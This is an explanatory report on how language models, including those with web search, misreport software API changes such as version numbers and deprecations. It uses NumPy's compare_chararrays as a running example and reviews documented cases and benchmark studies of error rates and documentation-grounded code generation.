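# False API changes reported by language models with web search, and the rule that every factual conclusion needs a source link

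## What is an API change, and how does a model with web search report one?

Programmers now ask language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, many questions they used to look up in manuals. They often ask what changed between two versions of a piece of software. Models with web search can look this up before answering, and they usually include links. Even with a working link, an answer may report a change that never happened or give the wrong version number for a real one. One remedy is a rule that every factual conclusion must have a source that supports it. A small change in the NumPy package introduces the software terms that make these errors and the rule easier to understand.

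### The terms, and one real change

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions, parameters and endpoints through which one program uses another. A function is a named operation, its parameters are the values a program passes to it, and endpoints are the web addresses where an online service accepts requests. For example, NumPy, a free Python package for numerical work, has a function called `compare_chararrays` that compares two lists of words entry by entry. It takes the two lists, a comparison sign such as ">", and a setting for ignoring spaces at the end of each word. In an example from NumPy's reference manual, comparing "a, b, cde" with "a, a, dec" using ">" produces false, true, false. A program has to call the function by its exact name, so if a later version of NumPy lacks that name, the program stops with an error when it reaches the call.

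NumPy's version numbers have three parts, which count major, minor and patch releases, in that order. A major release can include changes that would break too many existing programs to be allowed in a minor one. Version 2.0.0 was the first major release since 2006, according to NumPy's release notes, the document in which developers list what they changed in a version. Patch releases fix bugs, and NumPy describes version 2.2.5 as fixing those found after 2.2.4. Each part is a whole number, so NumPy 1.26 is a much later version than NumPy 1.9.

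A deprecation is a notice that programmers should stop using a feature because it may be removed, though it still works. A removal takes the feature out. Gommers set out NumPy's policy in a public design document, *NEP 23* (2018). Under this policy, a deprecation must give the version in which it starts and an alternative to the old feature, or a reason if there is no clear alternative. NumPy must then wait at least two releases, about a year at its pace, before removing the feature, and the release notes must list both the deprecation and the removal. For example, NumPy deprecated the function `row_stack` in 2.0 and removed it in 2.5.

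NumPy 2.0.0 removed the shorter of two names for `compare_chararrays` but kept the function. NumPy's list of removals for that version describes `np.compare_chararrays` as "removed from the main namespace", with the instruction to use `np.char.compare_chararrays` instead. A namespace is a group of names, and `np` is the usual abbreviation for NumPy in code. The manual page for version 1.19 already has the function under `np.char`. NumPy's migration guide, which explains how to update old programs, gives the same old and new names. According to the guide, the developers deprecated, removed or moved about 100 members of the main namespace in version 2.0.0.

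### Six fields

A complete report of an API change has six fields: the package, the symbol (the exact name of the function or other element), the kind of change, the version, the replacement and the source. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other five are right.

| Field | Correct entry | A wrong entry, with the rest correct |
|---|---|---|
| Package | NumPy | SciPy, a related package |
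| Symbol | `np.compare_chararrays` | `np.compare_chararray`, without the final s |
| Kind of change | Removal from the main namespace | Deprecation |
| Version | 2.0.0 | 1.26.0 |
| Replacement | `np.char.compare_chararrays` | `np.strings.compare_chararrays` |
| Source | Release notes for 2.0.0 | Release notes for 2.5.0 |

All of these mistakes are plausible, and NumPy's own pages contain a few of them. Directly below the entry for `compare_chararrays`, NumPy announces the deprecation of `charrarray`, a misspelling of `chararray`. The migration guide repeats the misspelling and lists the name in a table of removed members, although the release notes list it as deprecated. The release notes were right, because NumPy removed `numpy.chararray` only in version 2.5.0 and gave 2.0 as the version that deprecated it. A model that relied only on the guide would report the wrong kind of change and link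 to an official source for it.

Researchers also use "deprecation" more loosely than NumPy does. *CODEMENV* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems about moving code between versions, applies it to functions that a later version no longer has. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts deprecated and removed APIs in one class. The difference matters to developers because a program that uses a deprecated function still runs today.

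A page can list a change without giving its version. NumPy keeps official draft release notes online under the heading "NumPy 2.xx.x", which list many changes but not the number of the release that will contain them. Most of those changes later appeared in the notes for 2.5.0, but anyone who read the draft first had to look elsewhere for the number or guess. Small version errors matter more than some tests allow. Cheng and colleagues accept a version within 0.5 of the correct one. Read literally, their formula would accept "2.5" for a change made in 2.0, and also "1.9", which differs by only 0.1 but is many releases away.

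The correct replacement is `np.char.compare_chararrays`, because the function stayed in `np.char`. It is easy to name `np.strings` by mistake, since NumPy 2.0 introduced that namespace and NumPy recommends its functions for future work. NumPy's *Legacy fixed-width string functionality* documents `np.char`, which the developers may deprecate later, so the correct replacement could also go out of date.

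### From question to answer

Suppose a developer asks whether `np.compare_chararrays` still works in the current NumPy. A model with web search can draw on the text its search returns and on its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it retains from training. Parametric knowledge ends at the *training cutoff*, the date the model's training data ends. Ashik and colleagues treated library versions released after December 2023, including NumPy 2.0, as beyond the cutoff of the models they tested, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini. The training data of newer models probably covers the 2.0 changes many times, so for those models the open questions are about later releases.

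The model determines whether to search. In Anthropic's web search tool for developers, Claude determines when to search based on the prompt. The system then runs the searches and returns the results, and this cycle can repeat before the final answer. If the model does not search, it fills in all six fields, including any link, from what it learned in training.

When the model does search, the wording of its query affects the results. A query with only the function's name is likely to return manual pages on how to use it, while one that adds "removed" or "2.0 release notes" is more likely to return pages about the change.

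Next the model selects pages. For each result, Anthropic supplies the address, the title and the date the site was last updated. OpenAI treats searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, so a model can answer from a list of results without opening a page. Selecting the right page for `compare_chararrays` is hard because NumPy has several official pages with the same title. An older page still has an example that calls `np.compare_chararrays`, which fails in version 2.0. The example on the 2.0 page uses the longer name. In a banner on the page for version 1.19, NumPy warns that the page documents an old release, but a model that receives only the middle of the page doesn't receive the warning.

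The model, or software working for it, then extracts or summarises the text, and fields can be lost in the process. NumPy's migration guide has a table with removed names on the left and advice on the right. One plain-text extraction of the guide omits the left-hand column. A reader can still work out what "It's still available as np.char.compare_chararrays" refers to, but "Use np.inf instead" appears several times with nothing to show which names it replaces. The advice for `product` should point to `np.prod`, but it reads only "Use instead."

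The model writes its conclusion from both the retrieved text and its parametric knowledge. When the two disagree (a *knowledge conflict*), the model does not always follow the retrieved text.

The last step is to attach a link. OpenAI stores each citation with the page's address and title and the citation's location in the answer, and Anthropic also includes the cited text. Developers can also ask for links in the prompt. The sample request in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Web search* ends with an instruction to include a source link. A link doesn't establish that the page supports the sentence next to it, so an *acceptance check* between one stage of work and the next compares the two.

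### Four kinds of error

An *invented change* is one that no version of the package contains. It can still be based on real documentation. NumPy's older manual page for `compare_chararrays` lists the parameters as `a`, `b` and `cmp_op`, while the page for 2.0 lists them as `a1`, `a2` and `cmp`. A model that reads both pages could easily infer that version 2.0 renamed the parameters. The removals, deprecations and compatibility notes for that release list no such change, and the difference may only be a correction to the manual.

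A model can also report a *real change with the wrong version or replacement*, for example by giving 1.26 as the version that removed `np.compare_chararrays`. Cheng and colleagues often saw wrong versions when they tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o without giving them documentation. In one problem, the models had to find what would fail when a program moved back to NumPy 1.16. GPT-4o mini correctly identified `np.set_printoptions` but gave the wrong version for the change.

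On the same problem, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo made a *missed change* error. They did not report `np.set_printoptions` and instead named `np.array2string`, with irrelevant changes from versions 1.17 and 1.18. Misses become more likely when a program contains more incompatible functions. Cheng and colleagues report that when there were two or three, models often detected only some of them. A missed change is also hard for the reader to notice, because the answer leaves it out and contains no false sentence to look up.

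The remaining kind is a *true statement with a link that does not support it*. Suppose a model correctly reports that `np.compare_chararrays` was removed in NumPy 2.0 and links to the release notes for 2.5.0. The link works and the page is official. The page covers the removal of the similarly named `numpy.chararray`, but `compare_chararrays` does not appear on it. Running the software would confirm the statement, so the error in the link can be found only by reading the page.

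### Why developers ask, and what an error costs

Developers ask about API changes because their programs depend on packages that other people keep changing. According to Ashik and colleagues, developers must follow the changes, learn the new ways of doing things and update existing code before it breaks. Gommers says that most NumPy users do not notice deprecation warnings, and that some wait more than a year or two before they upgrade, so they face several versions' worth of changes at once. A model with web search is an obvious source of help. When Anthropic opened web search to outside developers, The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research* mentioned looking up API documentation as one use for the company's coding tool.

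The harm depends on the error. If the model invents a change, the developer rewrites working code, perhaps with a function that does not exist. If the model reports a removal in too early a version, the developer may put off an upgrade for no reason. If it reports the removal in too late a version, the developer upgrades expecting the program to work, and the program fails.

For `compare_chararrays`, a missed change does fairly little harm. The program stops at the call, and NumPy says that in most cases a clear error message explains how to adapt the code. The longer name also works in earlier versions, so the developer can fix the code without supporting two variants. NumPy's *NEP 52*, the plan for the 2.0 clean-up, was meant to ensure this. Other changes in the same release produce no error. Adding an ordinary Python decimal to a NumPy number of the type `float32` used to give a result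 in the more precise `float64`. According to NumPy's migration guide, the result stays in `float32` from 2.0 on. A program that relied on the extra precision keeps running and returns slightly different numbers. Gommers considers a possible incorrect result worse than an error or even a crash, and a developer who has asked a model what changed and received a list without this item has little reason to look for it.

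## What cases have been documented, and how often do models get version facts wrong?

Accounts of these errors come from people who ran into one and wrote about it, while error rates come from researchers who asked a model many similar questions and counted the wrong answers. For both, it matters whether the model could search the web. A search might have prevented an error made from memory, but an error made after a search needs a different remedy. Cases can therefore be classified as "search on", "memory only" or, if the person who reported the case does not say, "unknown".

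### Individual cases

Two cases about version numbers involve Bugbot, a tool from the makers of the code editor Cursor that reviews proposed code changes and comments on likely bugs. In *Cursor Bugbot doesn't know iOS / Xcode 26 exists*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer complains that Bugbot flagged every change that checked for iOS 26, a version of Apple's iPhone software, because iOS 26 "doesn't exist". Bugbot also rejected version 26.0.1 of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. Its comment gave current Xcode versions as "typically in the 15.x-16.x range", suggested that the developer had mixed up two sets of version numbers, and warned of build failures. iOS 26 and Xcode 26.0.1 were both real, but a model whose training data ended while Xcode was at version 16 could easily flag 26 as a mistake.

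The other report, *FALSE BUG*, comes from a developer using a June 2025 version of Cursor. A change to the developer's program replaced the Anthropic model name `claude-3-5-sonnet-latest` with `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. Bugbot flagged the new name as invalid, giving as one reason that "Claude 4" did not exist, and warned that API calls would fail. The name was valid, so anyone who accepted the comment would have gone back to an older model unnecessarily.

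Neither developer says whether Bugbot searched the web, so we can't tell whether it relied on memory alone in either case. A quick search would probably have found Apple's or Anthropic's own pages, which suggests that it didn't search, but some review tools do. CodeRabbit's similar tool has web search on by default, and the details of a review can show whether the tool used it.

In a more widely reported case, ChatGPT described a feature that did not exist. Soundslice is a web service that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play back and edit. Holovaty's *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025) describes how the company's error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a rough way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters, which Soundslice had never supported. Holovaty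 was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it. PC Gamer reports that he later told 404 Media that about five to ten of these images had arrived each day for a month or two.

Soundslice considered posting notices telling new users that ChatGPT was wrong, but instead built an importer for ASCII tablature and changed the text in its scanner to mention it. Holovaty was glad to add a useful tool but uneasy about developing features in response to misinformation. He does not say whether ChatGPT had searched the web, so that is also unknown in this case. The claim that Soundslice can import ASCII tablature was false when ChatGPT first made it and became true some weeks or months later. Someone who checked it afterwards would find a page that supports it, and only the page's date would show that the original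 answer was wrong.

Other developers have done the same thing on purpose. Simon Willison, in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, a page of his programming blog, quotes Steve Yegge, who designed the command-line tool Beads for AI agents. Yegge watched which commands the agents tried to use and added the ones that did not exist, until nearly every guess worked. By January 2026 Beads had more than 100 subcommands. Only people who control the software can do this, so a developer who merely uses NumPy cannot change it to match a false statement about it.

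OpenCage had a similar problem to Soundslice's but could not solve it that way. The company sells an API for geocoding, which converts addresses into map coordinates and back. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenCage noticed that many new customers had heard of it from ChatGPT, made a handful of free requests and then stopped. Some said the service "didn't work". ChatGPT had recommended OpenCage for finding the location of a mobile phone from its number, and had supplied Python code to do it. OpenCage had never offered this and says it is technically incapable of it. It soon received support requests about the missing feature every day.

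ChatGPT probably answered from memory, given the date, although OpenCage does not discuss search. The company blames video tutorials that made the same false claim, and thinks ChatGPT learned it from them in training. It cannot prove this, but the timing fits, because OpenCage (2022) denied the claim in April of that year, before ChatGPT existed. So the model may have repeated an existing error, and searching might have led it to the same tutorials. OpenCage says the videos had brought it only a handful of frustrated sign-ups, far fewer than ChatGPT did.

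One case with search on comes from Google's AI overviews, the summaries above its search results. In December 2024 Willison searched for "encanto 2" after a journalist reported a strange result. The overview described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot, directors and a US release date of 25 August 2024. No such film existed. The overview linked to a wiki where fans write up imaginary sequels, and the release date came from the information box on the wiki's page. The error has the same form as a false version fact, because the overview reported a release that never happened and gave an exact date and a working link.

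Some of Willison's readers objected that this was not a hallucination, since the model had summarised the text it received. He accepted that the model was not at fault, but still counted the result as a bug in Google's overall system, which should handle searches for films that do not exist. Checking the date in the overview against its source would not have caught the error, because the wiki's box gave the same date. A reader had to notice that the site was a collection of fan fiction.

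*Search-Induced Issues in Web-Augmented LLM Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) retells a case closer to programming, from a report on the social network X. A user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy Solana tokens, a form of cryptocurrency, through a site called pump.fun. ChatGPT's search found docs.solanaapis.com, which looks from its address like API documentation but contained malicious code. When the script ran, it exposed the private key that protected the user's money. The account is second-hand, and it concerns a harmful source, not a false statement about what changed in an API.

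Some forum posts contain too little evidence to use. In *Documentation so bad that ChatGPT advised me to stop using OpenAI*, a participant quotes ChatGPT's statement that a passage it had quoted earlier "isn't present in the linked documentation". If that is true, the citation was unsupported, an error similar to the invented links that models also produce. But the same participant treats the exchange as an example of ChatGPT's tendency to agree with its users, and a model that apologises whenever someone challenges it may also apologise for a correct quotation. Without the original answer and the linked page, nobody can tell whether the quotation was correct.

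None of these cases is a confirmed example of a model with web search inventing an API change, and none involves an invented deprecation, with or without search. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. People who complain about a wrong answer seldom record which model they used, whether it searched or which pages it read, and a developer who spots a false deprecation may just correct the code without reporting it.

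### Error rates without search

The largest count of false version numbers comes from *From Guesswork to Grounded*, by Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing open-source packages. Sonatype had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, recommend upgrades for packages used in 856 business applications. The packages came from Maven, npm, PyPI and NuGet, the main public registries for Java, JavaScript, Python and .NET. A registry holds every published version of a package, so each recommended version can be checked against it. Of 36,870 recommendations, 27.76% named a version that does not exist. GPT-5 had no access to the registries, and Sonatype calls its recommendations "ungrounded", so the figure applies only to answers from memory.

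GPT-5 also gave a level of confidence with each recommendation:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Non-existent versions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 23 | 1.69% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 4,504 | 19.20% |
| Low | 12,048 | 5,708 | 47.38% |
| All | 36,870 | 10,235 | 27.76% |

GPT-5's confidence was a good indicator of which answers were wrong, but not a practical filter. A developer who kept only the high-confidence recommendations would have had to discard more than 96% of all recommendations. Keeping the medium-confidence ones as well would have left an error rate of about 18%. Only 23 of the 10,235 non-existent versions in the table came with high confidence, which contradicts Sonatype's own comment that the most alarming finding is that AI makes dangerous mistakes "with high confidence".

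The figure leaves out recommendations of real versions that were bad choices, such as `color` 5.0.1 and `color-string` 2.1.1, two JavaScript packages that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. That attack happened after GPT-5's training data ended. Following the model's advice would have made 345 components less secure. A version that does not exist does less damage, because the installation fails and the developer finds out at once.

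Sonatype has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Sonatype Guide, a product that gives AI agents live information about packages. It reports that its own approach produced no non-existent versions for the same 36,870 components. This is expected because Sonatype checks each recommendation against the registries, and any program that reads the list of published versions would achieve the same. The comparison shows the benefit of looking versions up, but not how often a coding assistant that can already do so gets them wrong. A second Sonatype study found a lower rate, about one in 16.

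A version number is one of the six fields in a report of an API change. Cheng and colleagues tested several of these fields together in CODEMENV, which has 922 problems based on 212 function changes in Python packages and 114 in Java packages. In each problem, the model receives some code and the package version it must run on. The model has to name the functions that will not work with that version, then give the kind of change for each, the version that introduced it and the replacement function, if there is one. The models received no documentation, so these scores also reflect memory alone.

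A model gets credit for naming the functions only if it lists all of them and no others. It gets credit for describing the change only if it correctly gives the kind of change, the version (within the 0.5 margin) and any replacement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Functions named (average) | Change described: Python, one function | Change described: Python, two or three functions | Change described: Java | Change described (average) |
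|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.32 | 26.01 | 13.09 | 63.28 | 34.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.32 | 18.73 | 6.28 | 68.95 | 31.32 |
| GPT-4o | 59.18 | 22.22 | 13.61 | 75.22 | 37.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.29 | 16.16 | 2.09 | 53.13 | 23.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.18 | 22.73 | 8.38 | 75.22 | 35.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.24 | 38.99 | 16.75 | 70.44 | 42.06 |

On average, the six models named the right functions about 60% of the time but described the change correctly only 34% of the time. The 34% is an average across three sets of problems, and the Java set raises it, so it overstates how well the models did on Python. They averaged about 68% on the Java problems, 24% on Python problems with one incompatible function, and 10% on Python problems with two or three.

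Cheng and colleagues do not give separate scores for the kind of change, the version and the replacement, so we cannot tell which field models get wrong most often. A model could also do fairly well on each field and still get a low combined score. If it got each of the three right 70% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). They say that DeepSeek-V3 did best because it could recall the version in which a change occurred, which most of the other models could not, and that Llama 3.1 8B did worst mainly because it often failed to name the replacement.

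Whether an answer is correct can depend on how one describes the change. Cheng and colleagues introduce their benchmark, CODEMENV, with `compare_chararrays`, which they say moved from `numpy` to `numpy.char`, but NumPy lists the change as a removal. CODEMENV has a "replacement" category for functions whose name changes, so a model that answered "removal" could be right according to NumPy and still be marked wrong.

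In the last part of each problem, the model rewrites the code for the required version, and Cheng and colleagues run the Python results against three tests. GPT-4o did best. When the code had a single incompatible function, GPT-4o's first attempt passed in 43.84% of cases for a move to a newer version and 31.60% for a move to an older one. Many failures occurred because the rewritten code still called a function that the required version did not support. On the harder Python problems, 50.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's code failed for this reason.

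These models are all old now, so their low scores are better evidence of what happens when a model's training data covers a function well but includes little about its history. Each new software release puts current models in the same position.

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier memory-only study, examined which functions models use, not what they report about them. The researchers collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. For example, PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated `torch.lstsq` in version 1.9 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The researchers then found 28,125 pieces of public code that used either function in a pair, cut each one off just before the line with the call, and had seven models write the next line. The models ranged from small ones built for code to the January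 2024 version of GPT-3.5.

Deprecated functions made up 25% to 38% of the relevant completions, depending on the model. A completion was relevant only if it used one of the two functions in the pair, and only 9% to 23% did. The rest called something else, which may have been good code. For GPT-3.5, 13.2% of completions were relevant and 37.4% of those used the deprecated function, so about 5% of all its completions did. The same calculation gives roughly 3% to 8% across the seven models.

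The surrounding code made a large difference. The models chose the deprecated function in 70% to 90% of relevant completions when the original programmer had used it, but in only 9% to 18% when the programmer had used the replacement. About a third of the test code had originally used the deprecated function, and a different share would have changed the overall rate. The rate also varied by library, from below 20% for NumPy to between roughly 50% and 70% for PyTorch. Many PyTorch functions had moved to a new namespace without any change in how programmers use them, so the surrounding code gave the models few clues about which version to call.

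Wang, Huang and colleagues also substituted the correct function name and let the model write the rest of the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls from each of the six open-source models, so the models could usually use the new function once they had its name. The study is weaker evidence about false reports, because a model that writes `torch.lstsq` has not stated that the function is current.

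### What changes when search is on

Wang, Sun and colleagues compared the same models with and without web search on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with tests that check each solution. Each model attempted every problem three times in each condition, and a problem counted as solved only if all three solutions passed. The researchers then counted the problems that a model solved only with search and those that it solved only without it.

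| System | Solved only with search | Solved only without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, OpenAI's own search | 23 | 17 |
| Claude, Anthropic's own search | 32 | 12 |
| Gemini, Google's own search | 35 | 25 |
| o4-mini, open-source search program | 48 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1, open-source search program | 15 | 15 |

Search helped overall, but it also broke answers that had been right. Across all nine systems, search introduced an average of 73 new errors for every 100 problems it newly solved. Results ranged from a clear gain for Claude with Anthropic's search to DeepSeek-R1, which gained and lost the same number of problems. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance. All three attempts had to succeed for a problem to count as solved, so a model that solved a problem inconsistently could pass in one condition and fail in the other.

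These figures do not carry over directly to version facts. MBPP+ problems need only basic Python, which models from 2025 already handled well, so search had little to add and a page about a slightly different problem could do harm. Search could help much more with a change made after a model's training cutoff, because the model cannot have learned about it in training. For the same reason, the model would also be less able to recognise a bad page.

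Some tests supply text about a change without a live search. Ashik and colleagues put descriptions of API updates into the prompt, and in one of their tests a model still gave the SciPy function `scipy.integrate.cubature` an option, "genz-malek", that does not exist. GitChameleon 2.0, a set of coding problems tied to particular library versions, also includes tests in which models are given documentation. In both cases the researchers judge the model's code, but a model can write working code without being able to say which version changed a function.

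None of these measurements show how often models with web search get version facts wrong, though this is the case developers meet most often. Sonatype and Cheng and colleagues tested models on version facts without search, and Wang, Sun and colleagues tested models with search on problems that had little to do with versions. Combining these results cannot give the error rate for version facts with search, which could be well below Sonatype's 27.76%.

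## Why can a model get the change wrong with the right documentation in front of it?

A model can give a wrong answer even when the search finds the right page. Suppose a developer asks about a function, and the system finds its current manual page and adds it to the model's input, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The model may still describe or use the function as it worked two versions earlier. Several research groups have measured how often this happens by giving models documentation and testing the code they write with it. These studies again test code rather than reports, but old and new usage can both influence either one.

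### How old usage gets into an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on its training and the text in its input. Training raises the probability of whatever often appeared in similar text. If programmers have called a function the same way for ten years, that usage appears in thousands of programs, tutorials and forum answers, while the new usage may appear in the input only once.

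How often a function appears in training code has a large effect on whether a model calls it correctly. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 short tasks that each need one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. Without documentation, GPT-4o wrote a valid call in 93.66% of the tasks whose function appears more than 100 times, but in only 38.58% of those whose function appears ten times or fewer.

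Once a function changes, that repetition favours the wrong answer. For example, SciPy removed `scipy.histogram` from its main namespace, and programmers should now use `numpy.histogram`. A model that learned the old call in training and has this advice in its input can write either call. It can also mix the two, with the new call on one line and the old call on another, or produce a name that neither package contains. An early token can determine which call the model writes, because after `scipy.` the most probable continuation is something from SciPy. This fits the earlier result of Wang, Huang and colleagues, who fixed most deprecated calls by inserting the correct function name and letting the model finish the line. When a model describes the change in a sentence, it also produces the version number and the replacement one token at a time.

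### A test with 270 changes

To test this conflict, Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes from eight Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. Of these, 45 deprecated or removed a function, 128 modified an existing one and 97 added a new one. They then asked 11 models, all with training data from before that date, to write a short program demonstrating each updated function. Every prompt contained a brief description of the change, such as the advice about `scipy.histogram`. In a second round, the prompt also contained the function's official documentation, including its parameters and usage notes.

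An output "adopted" the change if it used the updated API, even incorrectly. GPT-5 mini classified the outputs, and its labels matched the researchers' on 91.4% of the 1,000 outputs they checked by hand. The researchers then ran only the programs that had adopted the change, using the library version that introduced it, so the executable rate is a share of those programs only.

With only the description, 74.64% of outputs adopted the change, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, 92.87% adopted it, and 66.36% of those ran. These averages give the three kinds of change equal weight. Adding up the researchers' counts for all 2,970 outputs in each round shows that about 34% both adopted the change and ran when the prompt had only the description, compared with about 58% when it included documentation. Documentation helped more than anything else in the study, but about two in five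 outputs still failed to do both with the correct page in the prompt.

The next table gives averages across the 11 models, in per cent, worked out from the results for each model.

| Kind of change | Adopted, description only | Adopted, with documentation | Ran, description only | Ran, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 59.2 | 94.7 | 45.7 | 77.2 |
| Modified | 76.9 | 87.1 | 44.4 | 58.2 |
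| New | 88.0 | 96.7 | 37.5 | 63.7 |

Deprecations were the easiest changes once the models had documentation, probably because the replacement is often an older function. Ashik and colleagues count 27 of the 45 replacements as predating December 2023, so the models could have learned them in training. Modified functions were the hardest. The name usually stays the same and often only one parameter changes, so a model can begin the call correctly and then continue with the parameters it learned. When a function has a new name, the old call differs from the documentation from the start.

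For two models, documentation made the code for modified functions worse. Of the CodeLlama 13B outputs that adopted the change, 44 out of 105 worked with the description alone, and 17 out of 119 worked with documentation. For GPT-4o mini, the strongest model overall, the result went from 94 out of 121 to 87 out of 124. More outputs adopted the change with documentation, and the additional ones may have been harder cases. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of working programs also fell. GPT-4o mini's loss of seven programs might be chance, but CodeLlama's drop is too large for that, and Ashik and colleagues do not explain it.

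### What the failures looked like

The researchers used GPT-5 mini to sort the failures that remained after they gave the models documentation and extra instructions to reason and check their work. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 45 of 50 cases.

In 195 outputs the model had not adopted the change at all. Of these, 42.1% left out what the prompt asked for, 16.4% used only the old API and 12.3% mixed old and new. In one of the omissions, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in version 2.0, but called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. That program probably works for a developer who only needs the unique values, but it doesn't show how to use the new function.

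Another 781 outputs adopted the change but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures. In 16%, the model called the right function but assumed something false about its behaviour, such as the type of result it returns. The largest group, 47.9%, were unrelated to the update and included ordinary syntax errors.

Wrong parameters were more common than omissions. They appeared in about 208 outputs (26.6% of a group of 781), while omissions appeared in 82 (42.1% of the 195 failures to adopt). The percentages are not directly comparable because they describe groups of different sizes. An invented function appeared in 63% of the failures to adopt a new function, but the adoption rates imply only 19 such failures, so the 63% represents about 12 outputs out of more than 1,000. Modified functions account for 173 of the 195 failures to adopt, and the two smallest models produced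 nearly half of the 195.

Outdated knowledge also explains fewer of these errors than the term "knowledge conflict" suggests. A newly added function has no old usage, although a similar function may exist, as with `np.unique`. Yet among programs that adopted the change, only 63.7% ran for new functions, not much more than the 58.2% for modified ones. *Learning from Execution* (2026) tested models on private code libraries, whose old versions are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Even when the models always received the right API documents, every model solved fewer than 60% of the problems on the first attempt. One program called `ndx.average`, which was not in the documents. The model may have taken the name from NumPy's `average` function. Some errors made with the right page in the input are therefore ordinary mistakes with an unfamiliar function, which a model with no outdated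 knowledge would also make.

### Official release notes can also produce false changes

Ashik and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to extract the 270 changes from release notes. For each change, the model recorded the library, the version, the function and a short description. Two of the researchers then checked the entries and removed those that were in the wrong category or were not real API changes.

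This preparatory step is the part of the study most like a programmer asking a model what changed. GPT-5 mini, which is newer than all 11 models tested, produced false entries even though it was working from the developers' own release notes. The researchers do not report how many false entries they removed, so the error rate is unknown. Release notes list bug fixes and behaviour changes alongside API changes, so a model could misreport an entry even when the notes don't conflict with its training.

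### Asking the model to check its own code

Ashik and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt with full documentation. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons through the task before it writes code, raised the executable rate only from 66.4% to 67.9%. Adding self-reflection, in which the model goes through a checklist after writing a program and rewrites the program if any check fails, raised it to 73.9%. For deprecated functions, the checklist requires that the old function is absent, the replacement has all its required parameters, the program contains no invented arguments, and the code is valid and able to run.

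The reported total gain of 11.33% is relative to the starting rate and equals about 7.5 percentage points. Most of it came from modified functions, where the rate rose from 58.2% to 67.9%, and new functions, where it rose from 63.7% to 74.8%. The rate for deprecated functions rose by less than two points. CodeLlama 13B recovered completely from its sharp drop on modified functions, going from 17 working programs to 77.

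After self-reflection, about 67% of all 2,970 outputs adopted the change and ran, compared with 58% before it. Self-reflection probably helps because checking code is a different task from writing it. While writing, the model may use familiar parameters instead of the new ones. When it checks, it has both the finished call and the documentation in its input and has to find a difference between them. It can still miss one, as when GPT-4o mini used `np.unique` instead of the new function even with these instructions. The model also has to judge whether the code will run without running it.

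### When to leave documentation out

If models always followed the text in their input, most of the conflicts above would disappear, but every wrong page would produce a wrong answer. Jain and colleagues measured both effects in 2024 with CloudAPIBench. In their system, the model first writes a tentative call. A program then looks up documentation for functions with names similar to the one called and adds it to the prompt, and the model writes the call again. The researchers controlled how often the program found the right function. They counted a call as valid if its arguments fitted the function's real parameters, which is a less demanding test than running the code.

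When StarCoder2 3B, a small coding model, always received the right documentation page, its share of valid calls rose from 41.80% to 88.75%. Most of the gain came from the list of parameters. The function's name alone raised the share to 52.73%. Adding the required and optional parameters raised it to 86.82%, with less than a tenth of the full page's text. A summary that leaves out the parameters therefore removes most of the benefit, even if everything in it is true.

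The results were very different when the program found the right page only half the time. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's calls that were valid. "Common" functions appear more than 100 times in the training collection, and "rare" ones appear ten times or fewer.

| Documentation in the prompt | Common functions | Functions in between | Rare functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
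| Always | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| Selectively | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

GPT-4o did poorly on rare functions without documentation, so even an unreliable source of documentation helped. It already had the right answer for common functions, and the wrong pages lowered its score on them by 39 points. Four weaker models in the same test lost between 18 and 26 points, which suggests that GPT-4o was more likely to follow the wrong pages. For StarCoder2 3B, documentation lowered scores on common functions unless the right page was retrieved more than 80% of the time.

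The last row of the table shows *selective retrieval*, in which the system adds documentation only when the model seems to need it. The system retrieves documentation if the function name in the tentative call is missing from an index of all existing functions, or if the model gave any token of the name a probability below 0.8. For GPT-4o, this happened in 3.41% of tasks with common functions and 50.56% of tasks with rare ones.

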